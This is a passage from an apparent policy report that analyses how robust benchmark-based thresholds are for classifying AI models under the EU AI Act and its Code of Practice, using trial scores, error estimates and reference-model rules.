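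$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Two identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated ones have about 0. Researchers often use tau to check whether a shorter test preserves a ranking, as *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) does for small samples of questions.

### What the removal tests found

The 33 models form 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 pairs. Removing one of the four benchmarks gave a tau between 0.913 and 0.932. Removing MMLU-Pro gave the lowest tau, with 505 pairs staying in the same order and 23 swapping, since (505 − 23)/528 is 0.913. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the scores also gave 0.913.

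Hobbhahn and colleagues also removed two benchmarks at a time, which gave a tau between 0.799 and 0.883. The ranking changed most when they removed MMLU-Pro and HumanEval and kept only GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, which caused 53 pairs to swap order.

They call these tests preliminary and say a more rigorous analysis is needed, but they still conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". This is fair for the ranking as a whole, because more than 95% of pairs keep their order when any one benchmark is removed. But the regulator only needs to know which models reach the threshold, and the test results don't include how many models cross it.

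### How many models match GPT-4o on each benchmark

The JRC proposal does not include the counts of crossings below. They come from comparing the proposal's published trial scores with GPT-4o's, and they exclude GPT-4o itself.

| Basis for the comparison | Other models at or above GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| HumanEval alone | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro alone | 6 |
| Composite score from all four | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 12 |
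| MATH level 5 alone | 13 |

The counts differ this much because GPT-4o is better at some subjects than others. It ranks fifth of 33 models on HumanEval but only 14th on MATH level 5, so its score is harder to match in programming than in mathematics. The count also varies by benchmark for other reference models. If the reference model were Llama 3.1 405B, seven other models would match it on MMLU-Pro and 20 on GPQA Diamond.

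Only o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match GPT-4o on all four benchmarks, while 17 models fall short on every one. The remaining 11 match it on some benchmarks but not others, so a regulator using a single benchmark could classify any of them either way, depending on which benchmark it chose.

Some of these 11 pass for poor reasons. The MATH count includes Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose mathematics scores look like errors. On GPQA Diamond, Amazon's Nova Pro has exactly the same score as GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus are ahead by the equivalent of one question. Google's old Gemini 1.0 Pro also passes on GPQA Diamond, with 50.0%, although it ranks 22nd on the composite score. Without the two suspicious Llama scores, 11 models still pass on mathematics and four on programming.

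### Removing benchmarks from the composite score

Regulators are unlikely to use a single benchmark, so the removal tests are a more realistic check. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the published weights to the remaining benchmarks.

| Benchmarks removed | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap | Other models at or above GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | 9 |
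| GPQA Diamond | 0.928 | 19 | 9 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.920 | 21 | 7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | 10 |
| MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond | 0.883 | 31 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond and HumanEval | 0.883 | 31 | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro and MATH level 5 | 0.867 | 35 | 7 |
| MATH level 5 and HumanEval | 0.864 | 36 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5 | 0.848 | 40 | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro and HumanEval | 0.799 | 53 | 12 |

Three models can change classification when the regulator removes one of the four benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B no longer qualifies without MATH level 5, on which it scores almost 13 points higher than GPT-4o. Mistral Large also scores higher than GPT-4o on MATH level 5 but lower on the other three benchmarks, so it qualifies if any one of those three is removed. GPT-4o mini qualifies without MMLU-Pro, on which it scores 10 points lower than GPT-4o.

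The class changes more when only two benchmarks are used. With MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, both Gemini 1.5 models and Qwen drop out, leaving only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Gemini 1.5 Pro misses the class by 0.01, although it ranks fourth in the full trial. With GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, Mistral and Amazon each have a model in the class. Llama 2 7B also gets in, but only because of its implausible mathematics score.

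Some models pass by such small margins that their classification depends on the weights. Mistral Large passes by 0.014 without GPQA Diamond, and Gemini 1.5 Flash still passes by 0.025 without MATH level 5. A regulator that removed a benchmark would probably rerun the PCA on the other three, which gives MMLU-Pro a larger relative weight. Gemini 1.5 Flash then falls just below GPT-4o in both cases, and Mistral Large no longer passes without GPQA Diamond. This leaves seven passing models instead of nine without GPQA Diamond, and six instead of seven without MATH level 5.

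Rerunning the PCA doesn't change the other counts. With only two benchmarks left, it was unlikely to, because PCA gives two positively correlated, standardised benchmarks equal weight, and the published weights are already nearly equal.

### Why a high rank correlation can hide these changes

Only 32 of the 528 pairs include GPT-4o, and only those pairs affect the classification. Suppose GPT-4o fell from ninth place to 17th while the other models kept their order. The number of other models at or above it would double from eight to 16. But only eight pairs would swap, so tau would be 0.970, higher than in any of the removal tests.

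Most of the remaining pairs are also easy to rank. The trial's composite scores run from about −4 to 3, and almost any sensible benchmark will rank o3-mini above Llama 2 13B. Such pairs raise tau without testing whether the method can separate models near the threshold.

The five models ranked eighth to twelfth, from Qwen2.5-72B to Nova Pro, are within 0.37 of each other. Removing MMLU-Pro reverses the order of three of their ten pairs. Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini both move above GPT-4o and trade places with each other. Tau is 0.4 for these five models, compared with 0.913 for all 33.

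Hobbhahn and colleagues had a good reason to include weak models, since PCA needs a wide range of scores to find the main direction in which models differ. A robustness test needs a different group of models, so the regulator could calculate tau for only the ten or so nearest the reference model. It could also skip rank correlations and report which models change class when each benchmark is removed. This second option is easier to understand, and it would show a provider which benchmark its classification depends on.

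### The same problem in other benchmark sets

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) studied the results of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Different selections of tasks produced very different top fives. However, models that did badly on every task generally could not reach the top five with any selection.

In the 33-model trial, 17 models failed on every benchmark. A benchmark set can therefore reliably exclude weak models even when it is a poor way to decide which of several good models belong in the top group. This supports Hobbhahn and colleagues' idea of screening out weak models early, as long as the runs work properly.

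Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*, compare a benchmark set to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They measured how differently the tasks in a set rank the models, which they call diversity, and how much the final ranking moves after changes that shouldn't matter. The paper's software, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), gives adding weak models as an example of such a change.

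Adding a weak model to a comparison can change which of two stronger models comes first. Suppose a regulator ranks models on five tasks and adds up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A wins with a total of 7 to B's 8. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's total rises to 9 and B's stays at 8, so B now wins even though neither A nor B has changed.

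Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmark sets that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that the more diverse sets were more sensitive to trivial changes. This is a problem for the JRC method, which requires benchmarks that are as diverse as possible. Four similar mathematics tests would give a very stable ranking, but the law concerns capabilities in general, so the regulator has to accept some instability to cover them. Keeping the formula fixed between reviews at least avoids the instability caused by new models.

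*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a statistical model to agents' results on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, to separate the effects of the task, the AI model, the scaffold and the benchmark. It also estimated how much an AI model's relative performance shifts from one benchmark to another. The typical shift was 0.52 on a log-odds scale, which means that an AI model that would solve 50% of comparable tasks on an average benchmark would solve about 63% on one that suits it and 37% on one that doesn't.

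That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine benchmarks, and the plausible range for the benchmark that suits the model is 53% to 69%. Particular combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark add another shift of about the same size. Running more tasks from the same benchmark doesn't remove either effect, because those tasks all suit the same models. A regulator that wanted the classification to depend less on its choice of benchmarks would need more benchmarks, which cost much more to set up than extra tasks.

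Another possible remedy is to let an algorithm choose the benchmarks. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), a paper on classifying time series such as sensor readings, looks for small groups of datasets that preserve the ranking from a larger pool. Using fewer benchmarks would save money, but someone would still have to decide which ones belong in the pool. If most of the pool tests mathematics, a small set that reproduces its ranking will favour the same mathematically strong models.

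### Differences between families of models

Apart from chance, the choice of benchmarks matters little unless models differ in more than general ability. Epoch AI's data suggests that they also differ by family, because Claude models stand out on a weak second component. But when Epoch AI compared its components with those in random data of the same shape, the second was of borderline statistical significance, and the later ones were no larger than noise.

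The second component has high positive weights on tasks where a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company. It has negative weights on two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models, including two versions of GPT-4o.

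The choice of benchmarks affects a comparison with GPT-4o. Including many agent tasks would make the threshold easier for Claude models to reach, while including many mathematics or vision tasks would make it harder. The effect is small compared with that of general ability, so it wouldn't make a weak Claude model score as a strong one, but it could change the result when two models are otherwise about equal.

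If Epoch AI's pattern holds, the two agent benchmarks in the full JRC proposal would help Claude models a little. But neither has one of the largest weights in the second component, so the effect could be negligible.

### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of how far one group of models trails another also depend on the benchmarks. A model is six months behind if it performs about as well as the leading models did six months before its release. This is a reference-model comparison in reverse: the tester starts with the new model and looks for the older one it matches.

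Based on its index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, UK AISI's estimate was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

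The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks. If Opus 4.6 were the reference model, DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass on four of them.

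| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Harder science problems | 72% | 74% |
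| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 90.6% on the five science and mathematics benchmarks and Opus 4.6 averages 88.8%, so DeepSeek would pass. On the other four, DeepSeek averages 49% and Opus 62%, so DeepSeek would clearly fail. A regulator would therefore put the two models in the same class if it used mostly academic questions, but not if it used mostly agent tasks and puzzles. Three of the four benchmarks in the JRC trial are academic.

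DeepSeek doesn't seem to have inflated its scores. CAISI ran the model on its own computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from which benchmarks each side ran.

Contamination may explain part of the gap, because DeepSeek did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both of the benchmarks whose questions aren't public, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. But DeepSeek also appears to be weaker at this kind of work, since it was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a public platform. The CTF result is slightly uncertain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

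CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made a model look bad, but it still had to decide how much each should count. It weighted its five fields equally, so the single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. If it had weighted each benchmark equally, mathematics would have counted three times as much as the puzzles, and DeepSeek would have looked better.

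The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* is sceptical of CAISI and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's results show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, but The Decoder points out that the gap has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis' index. The index combines different benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show whether CAISI or The Decoder is right.

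The same agency can also get different lags for one model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and to Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks. That put it about six months behind in general and four months behind in cybersecurity. With Opus 4.6 as the reference model, GLM-5.2 could pass on a set of cyber benchmarks and fail on a broader set. The six-month lag isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's eight-month lag, because by July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its results table and added ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software.

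Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was well behind the leading models at attacking computer systems. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Both results involve programming, but a regulator would class Kimi K3 among the most advanced models if it used the coding leaderboard and not if it used the simulated attack.

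### When the benchmarks change but the models don't

The disagreement continued in October, when Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals. It based this on LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026).

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also gave Artificial Analysis' latest scores, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, 28% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. Not all of the contrast is due to the benchmarks, because the models are different and new ones came out between the two reports. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across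 dozens of tests, close to Epoch AI's figure.

Tom's Hardware adds that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. The six-monthly reviews in the JRC proposal could affect a classification in the same way, since replacing a saturated benchmark can move a model across the threshold even if neither it nor the reference model has changed. To separate this from real progress, the regulator could score all the models near the threshold on both the old and new sets of benchmarks, and publish which ones change classification.

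## Deciding cases close to the line

Most models never come near the threshold, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would use their illustrative cut-offs to remove the weak ones in stages.

1. Run the model on MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, stop.
2. Run it on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. If it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", stop.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the composite score.

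In the 33-model trial, 14 models pass the first step. How many pass the second depends on how the regulator reads "respectively": 11 if failing either test excludes a model, or 13 if a model must fail both to be excluded. The two readings differ on Llama 3.1 405B, which fails only on GPQA Diamond, and Claude 3 Opus, which fails only on MATH level 5. The proposal's summary refers to models that do poorly on "individual benchmarks", which favours the stricter reading, but a legal text would have to state which reading applies.

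### When screening and the composite score disagree

Every model that scored above GPT-4o in the trial passes all the screening steps, so screening wouldn't have changed the result. It could easily change the result for another model, because strength on one benchmark can make up for weakness on another in a weighted total but not under a cut-off.

GPT-4o mini scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, so it fails the first step. Amazon's Nova Pro passes both steps, although its composite score is lower (0.739 against 0.798). If GPT-4o mini had answered 12 more GPQA Diamond questions correctly, it would have matched GPT-4o's composite score, but the regulator would not have given it those questions. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and perfect scores on the other three benchmarks would have a composite score of almost 4, higher than any model in the trial, and would still fail the first step.

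The cut-offs are also so close to GPT-4o's own scores that chance can affect how a model is classified. On a fresh set of 198 questions similar to those in GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would score below 40% about 13% of the time. Mistral Large, which scored 41.9%, would do so about 29% of the time.

A safer way to screen is to calculate the highest total a model could still reach. After three benchmarks, the regulator assumes a perfect score on HumanEval and calculates the composite score. Llama 3.1 405B could reach only about 0.85, so the regulator can drop it without risk of excluding a model that would have qualified. In the trial, this method keeps 12 models, the same 11 as the stricter reading plus GPT-4o mini. It costs a little more, since every model must take the three cheap tests. It would also screen out fewer models if the expensive agent benchmarks were still to come, because a perfect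 score on those would add more to the total.

### The standard error of the composite score

The composite score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so its chance error comes from theirs. If $w_i$ is the weight of benchmark *i* in the formula and $\text{SE}_i$ the standard error of the model's score on it, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{composite}} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 \, \text{SE}_i^2}$$

The errors add up in this way because the four benchmarks have different questions, so an unlucky selection on one doesn't affect the others. For GPT-4o, the calculation looks like this:

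| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error | Weight per point | Error in composite score | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.4 points | 0.026 | 0.010 | Under 1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.5 | 0.033 | 0.115 | 81% |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 1.4 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 6% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.3 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 13% |

The standard error of the composite score is about 0.13. Most of it comes from GPQA Diamond, which has few questions and the largest weight per point. Adding questions to MMLU-Pro would reduce the error by almost nothing. If GPQA Diamond had as many questions as MATH level 5, the error would fall to about 0.07.

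These figures are for a single run. The proposed protocol averages three runs on GPQA Diamond, but the trial seems to have used only one. Apart from two Llama 2 scores that look imputed, every GPQA Diamond score in the trial's table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, which would be unlikely if the scores were averages of three runs.

A rival model's composite score has an error of about the same size. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the models' scores has a standard error of about 0.18. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above it and GPT-4o mini is 0.20 below it, so the trial can't firmly separate any of them from the reference model.

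### How much pairing would help

The errors aren't really independent, because all the models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the error of a difference that uses the correlation *r* between two models' results on individual questions:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r \, \text{SE}_A \, \text{SE}_B}$$

If the correlation is zero, this is the ordinary formula for independent errors. If the correlation is one half and the two errors are equal, the error of the difference equals the error of a single model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found this equality to be a good rule of thumb on many benchmarks. By this rule, the error of the difference between GPT-4o and a nearby rival falls from 0.18 to about 0.13.

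Repeated runs also help more in a paired comparison. When the same questions are hard for both models, much of the remaining error comes from each model's answers varying between attempts, and averaging over runs reduces that part. Wang found that on a 500-question version of MATH, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the size of the error from varying answers. If the ratio were one half on the trial's benchmarks, three runs would reduce the error of the difference to about 0.09.

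The next table shows each model's distance from GPT-4o, first in composite score and then in standard errors. A distance usually has to be at least about two standard errors to count as a real difference.

| Model | Distance from GPT-4o | Independent errors | Paired, one run | Paired, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.344 above | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.115 above | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
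| Mistral Large | 0.051 below | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.195 below | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Nova Pro | 0.254 below | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.470 below | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

Pairing and repetition would settle the classification of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Nova Pro and probably GPT-4o mini. Qwen and Mistral Large would still be too close to the line to classify. The last two columns are estimates, because the trial's table has only total scores.

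### Skill on these questions or on all such questions

All these figures treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. AI 800-3, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI belongs to, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's exact questions from performance on the wider pool. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". On GPQA Diamond, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

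If the law set the threshold in terms of benchmark accuracy, close cases would be easier to decide, because the only chance error would be the variation between runs. In the earlier example, where half the questions are easy for the model and half are hard, this would cut the standard error on GPQA Diamond after three runs from 3.1 points to 1.2. But a provider could fairly object that the regulator had classified its model for doing well on 198 particular questions.

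NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. With data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages. However, it relies on more assumptions, so a provider would have more to dispute.

A second NIST document, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. A regulator could use these to see which cases are close, but would still need a rule for deciding them.

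### The added-noise tests

With 5 percentage points of random noise, 23 of the 528 pairs swapped places. Hobbhahn and colleagues also tried a smaller and a larger amount. With 2.5 points, 9 pairs swapped places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.966.

For the largest noise level, 10 points, the proposal gives two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182, with no explanation. The value 0.8182 corresponds to 48 swapped pairs out of 528. No whole number of swaps gives 0.7208, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the test. With either value, the ranking changes a good deal more than it does at 5 points.

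They describe these perturbations as big, but the smallest is about the size of the error already in the trial. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark gives the composite score a standard error of 0.13, the same as the chance error calculated above for GPT-4o. So we would expect a tau of roughly 0.966 if the same models answered a fresh set of questions and their errors were independent.

Even with this little noise, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o in about 39% of repetitions, GPT-4o mini would overtake it in about 14%, and Qwen would fall below it in about 26%. On average, nearly one of the 33 models would change classification in each repetition.

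### Three rules for "match or exceed"

The proposal has a threshold but no special rule for close cases. A regulator could interpret the Act's phrase "match or exceed" in at least three ways.

A rule could simply compare a model's composite score with the reference model's. Mistral Large scores 0.051 below GPT-4o, so it wouldn't be in the class, but four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would put it there. This rule doesn't systematically favor including or excluding models, since a model exactly as capable as GPT-4o would qualify about half the time.

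A more lenient rule would give the provider the benefit of the doubt and classify a model only if the evidence shows that it is better than the reference model. With a paired standard error of 0.13 and the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a model would need to lead by about 0.21. Mistral Large would stay outside the class, and Qwen would leave it even though it scores higher than the reference model.

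The strictest of the three rules would classify a model unless the evidence shows that it is worse than the reference model by some margin. A margin of 0.1 in the composite score equals one percentage point on each of the four benchmarks. With that margin, a model would have to score about 0.31 below GPT-4o to stay out of the class, which is the margin plus an allowance for chance. Mistral Large would now be in the class, because its provider couldn't show that it is weaker by that margin.

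| Rule | Mistral Large | Models in the class, including GPT-4o | Chance that a model equal to GPT-4o stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores | Out | 9 | 50% |
| Require proof that the model is above | Out | 8 | 95% |
| Require proof that it is at least 0.1 below | In | 12 | About 1% |

The lenient rule is hard to reconcile with the Act, because it would leave out almost every model that only matches the reference model. It would also cover fewer models when measurement is less precise. If the regulator halved the number of questions, the standard error would grow, and fewer models could be shown to be better than the reference model.

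Under the strict rule, by contrast, a provider that thinks its model is weaker has a reason to support more questions and runs, because a smaller error makes the weakness easier to prove. But the class would also include some models that really are below the line. To have an 80% chance of staying out, a model would have to be truly about 0.42 below GPT-4o, nearly as far below as Llama 3.1 405B. A regulator that found this too harsh could set the margin to zero, which would remove Nova Pro from the class and leave 11 models in it.

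Comparing the scores directly is the simplest of the three methods and the closest to what Hobbhahn and colleagues describe. It would be more defensible if the regulator ran extra questions whenever a model scored within two standard errors of the line. These would best be science questions, since science is the source of most of the error.

### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal"

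If a regulator counted a model as matching the reference model whenever a statistical test found no significant difference, the easiest way to have a model classified as a match would be to use a very small benchmark. With only ten questions, the difference between any two decent models is rarely statistically significant.

*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) compared ten models with an "anchor" model, which serves as the reference model, on 98 questions about Mexican regulation. The anchor got all 98 right and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 95 right. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.25), but the study couldn't show that the two models were equivalent either.

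In this example, the choice of statistical method can also decide the case. The *p*-value is consistent with an exact coin-toss test on the three questions where the models differed. The study's other method, resampling the questions, gave a 90% interval for the difference of 6.1 to 1.0 points below the anchor. If a rule excluded only models proven to score below the anchor, by any amount, gpt-oss-120b would be in the class under the coin-toss test but out under resampling. The regulator should therefore specify its method before anyone runs the tests.

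Proving that two models are equivalent takes many questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated how many are needed to show that a compressed model is within two percentage points of the original. The number depends mainly on churn, the share of questions on which the two models' results differ. Churn was 14% for one group of benchmarks and 4.8% for another. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of proving equivalence when the models are truly equal requires about 3,000 questions at 14% churn and about 1,000 at 4.8%.

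Models from different companies probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. If they disagreed on a quarter of the questions, the same calculation would require more than 5,000 questions. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would only be enough to show that two models were within about ten points of each other.

### What a provider can contest

At present, a high benchmark score alone doesn't oblige a provider to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as reproduced by PPC Land (2025), require notification only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A delegated act could add other triggers.

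The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the notification can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and should support this with benchmark results. If the model isn't finished, the provider can use forecast results, which add another source of error.

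The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is in effect a version of the strict rule. If GPT-4o were the reference model, Meta could point out that Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.47 lower, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The Commission would also consider that the model's estimated training compute is almost four times the threshold. A provider whose model scored only 0.05 lower would have little chance of succeeding.

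A model below the compute threshold carries no presumption for its provider to rebut. The Commission would have to justify designating it, so a close case would be more likely to be decided in the provider's favor. Two models with the same composite score could therefore be classified differently because one took more compute to train.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the extra duties. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must give reasons and let the provider respond to a draft of the decision. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission won't accept safety measures as grounds for exemption because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

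A provider whose model the Commission has designated using the criteria in Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A higher threshold or a much stronger generation of models might count as a new reason, but a more precise rerun of the original test might not, because it would only provide new evidence of what the model could already do at designation.

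## Using a reference model to claim lighter duties

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider can also compare it with a reference model that has already been through a risk assessment. If the provider shows that its model is no more capable and no more dangerous than the reference model, it can skip some of the extra duties.

The rules for using a reference model to claim lighter duties are in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the idea with Anthropic's three sizes of Claude. If Anthropic releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, he says, it will have little extra to do for them.

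### What makes a model a safe reference

Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, a model is a "safe reference model" for one risk at a time. It could qualify for cyber offence, for example, but not for biological weapons. It has to meet three conditions.

1. The model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office.
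2. The provider making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets older models qualify as reference models without an assessment under the Code. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all on the market by then, so each could qualify if nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable.

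The second condition makes it hard to use a competitor's closed model. The Code assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models and about any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. The reference model will therefore usually be the provider's own, whereas in classification the regulator chooses one for all providers.

### When another model is "similarly safe or safer"

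Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the model that would get the lighter duties, again for each risk separately.

1. After looking for risks, the provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. The new model's benchmark scores are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

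The benchmarks must be light-weight, at least state of the art, and cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. For cyber offence, the provider would need a test of hacking skills as well as a general test like MMLU-Pro. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

The third condition covers dangers that capability scores may not reflect. If a provider removed the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the model's scores on science and programming might not change, but it would be more likely to help an attacker.

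A model often exists in several versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Under the Code's glossary, a comparison uses only one version of each model. A provider therefore can't combine one version's programming score with another version's science score to make a stronger reference.

The provider runs the tests itself and benefits if the new model does badly. Under the Code, the provider should use state-of-the-art elicitation and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would be enough to expose a failure as bad as DeepSeek-R1's in the 33-model trial. Even if only 40% of a model's answers were unfinished, five random samples would include at least one unfinished answer 92% of the time.

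### Which duties become lighter

| Duty | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model (Appendix 3.5) | The provider can skip this for the risk concerned |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release (Measure 3.5) | The provider can skip this for the risk concerned |
| Update the report on a leading model every six months (Measure 7.6) | The provider can skip this if the model has the status for every identified risk |
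| Publish a summary of the model's report (Measure 10.2) | Not necessary |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework (Measure 10.2) | Not necessary if all the company's models have the status |

The provider still has to look for risks, apply safeguards, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on the model before release. The report must explain how both models meet their conditions. The listed exemptions are therefore narrower than Campos's summary suggests. However, the Code also refers to "reduced" parts of the risk assessment without specifying how far a provider can reduce them.

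Commitment 6 separately exempts providers from the duty to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The provider can use any company's open model for the comparison and doesn't need inside knowledge of it. But the commitment doesn't specify any benchmarks, or whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at everything. On Epoch AI's index, the open model GLM-5.2 was about nine points ahead of OpenAI's o1 in September 2026, but a closed model at o1's overall level could still be better than GLM-5.2 at one dangerous skill.

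### Every benchmark or one total

The Code requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on each benchmark, whereas the classification method of Hobbhahn and colleagues adds the scores together. A low score in one subject can then offset a high score in another. This is a problem if the high score is in virology, for instance, because being bad at mathematics doesn't make a model's knowledge of viruses safer.

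In the 33-model trial, 24 models have a lower composite score than GPT-4o, but only 17 of them score at or below it on all four benchmarks. The other seven, listed below, score above it on at least one.

| Model | Composite score below GPT-4o by | Largest lead over GPT-4o on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
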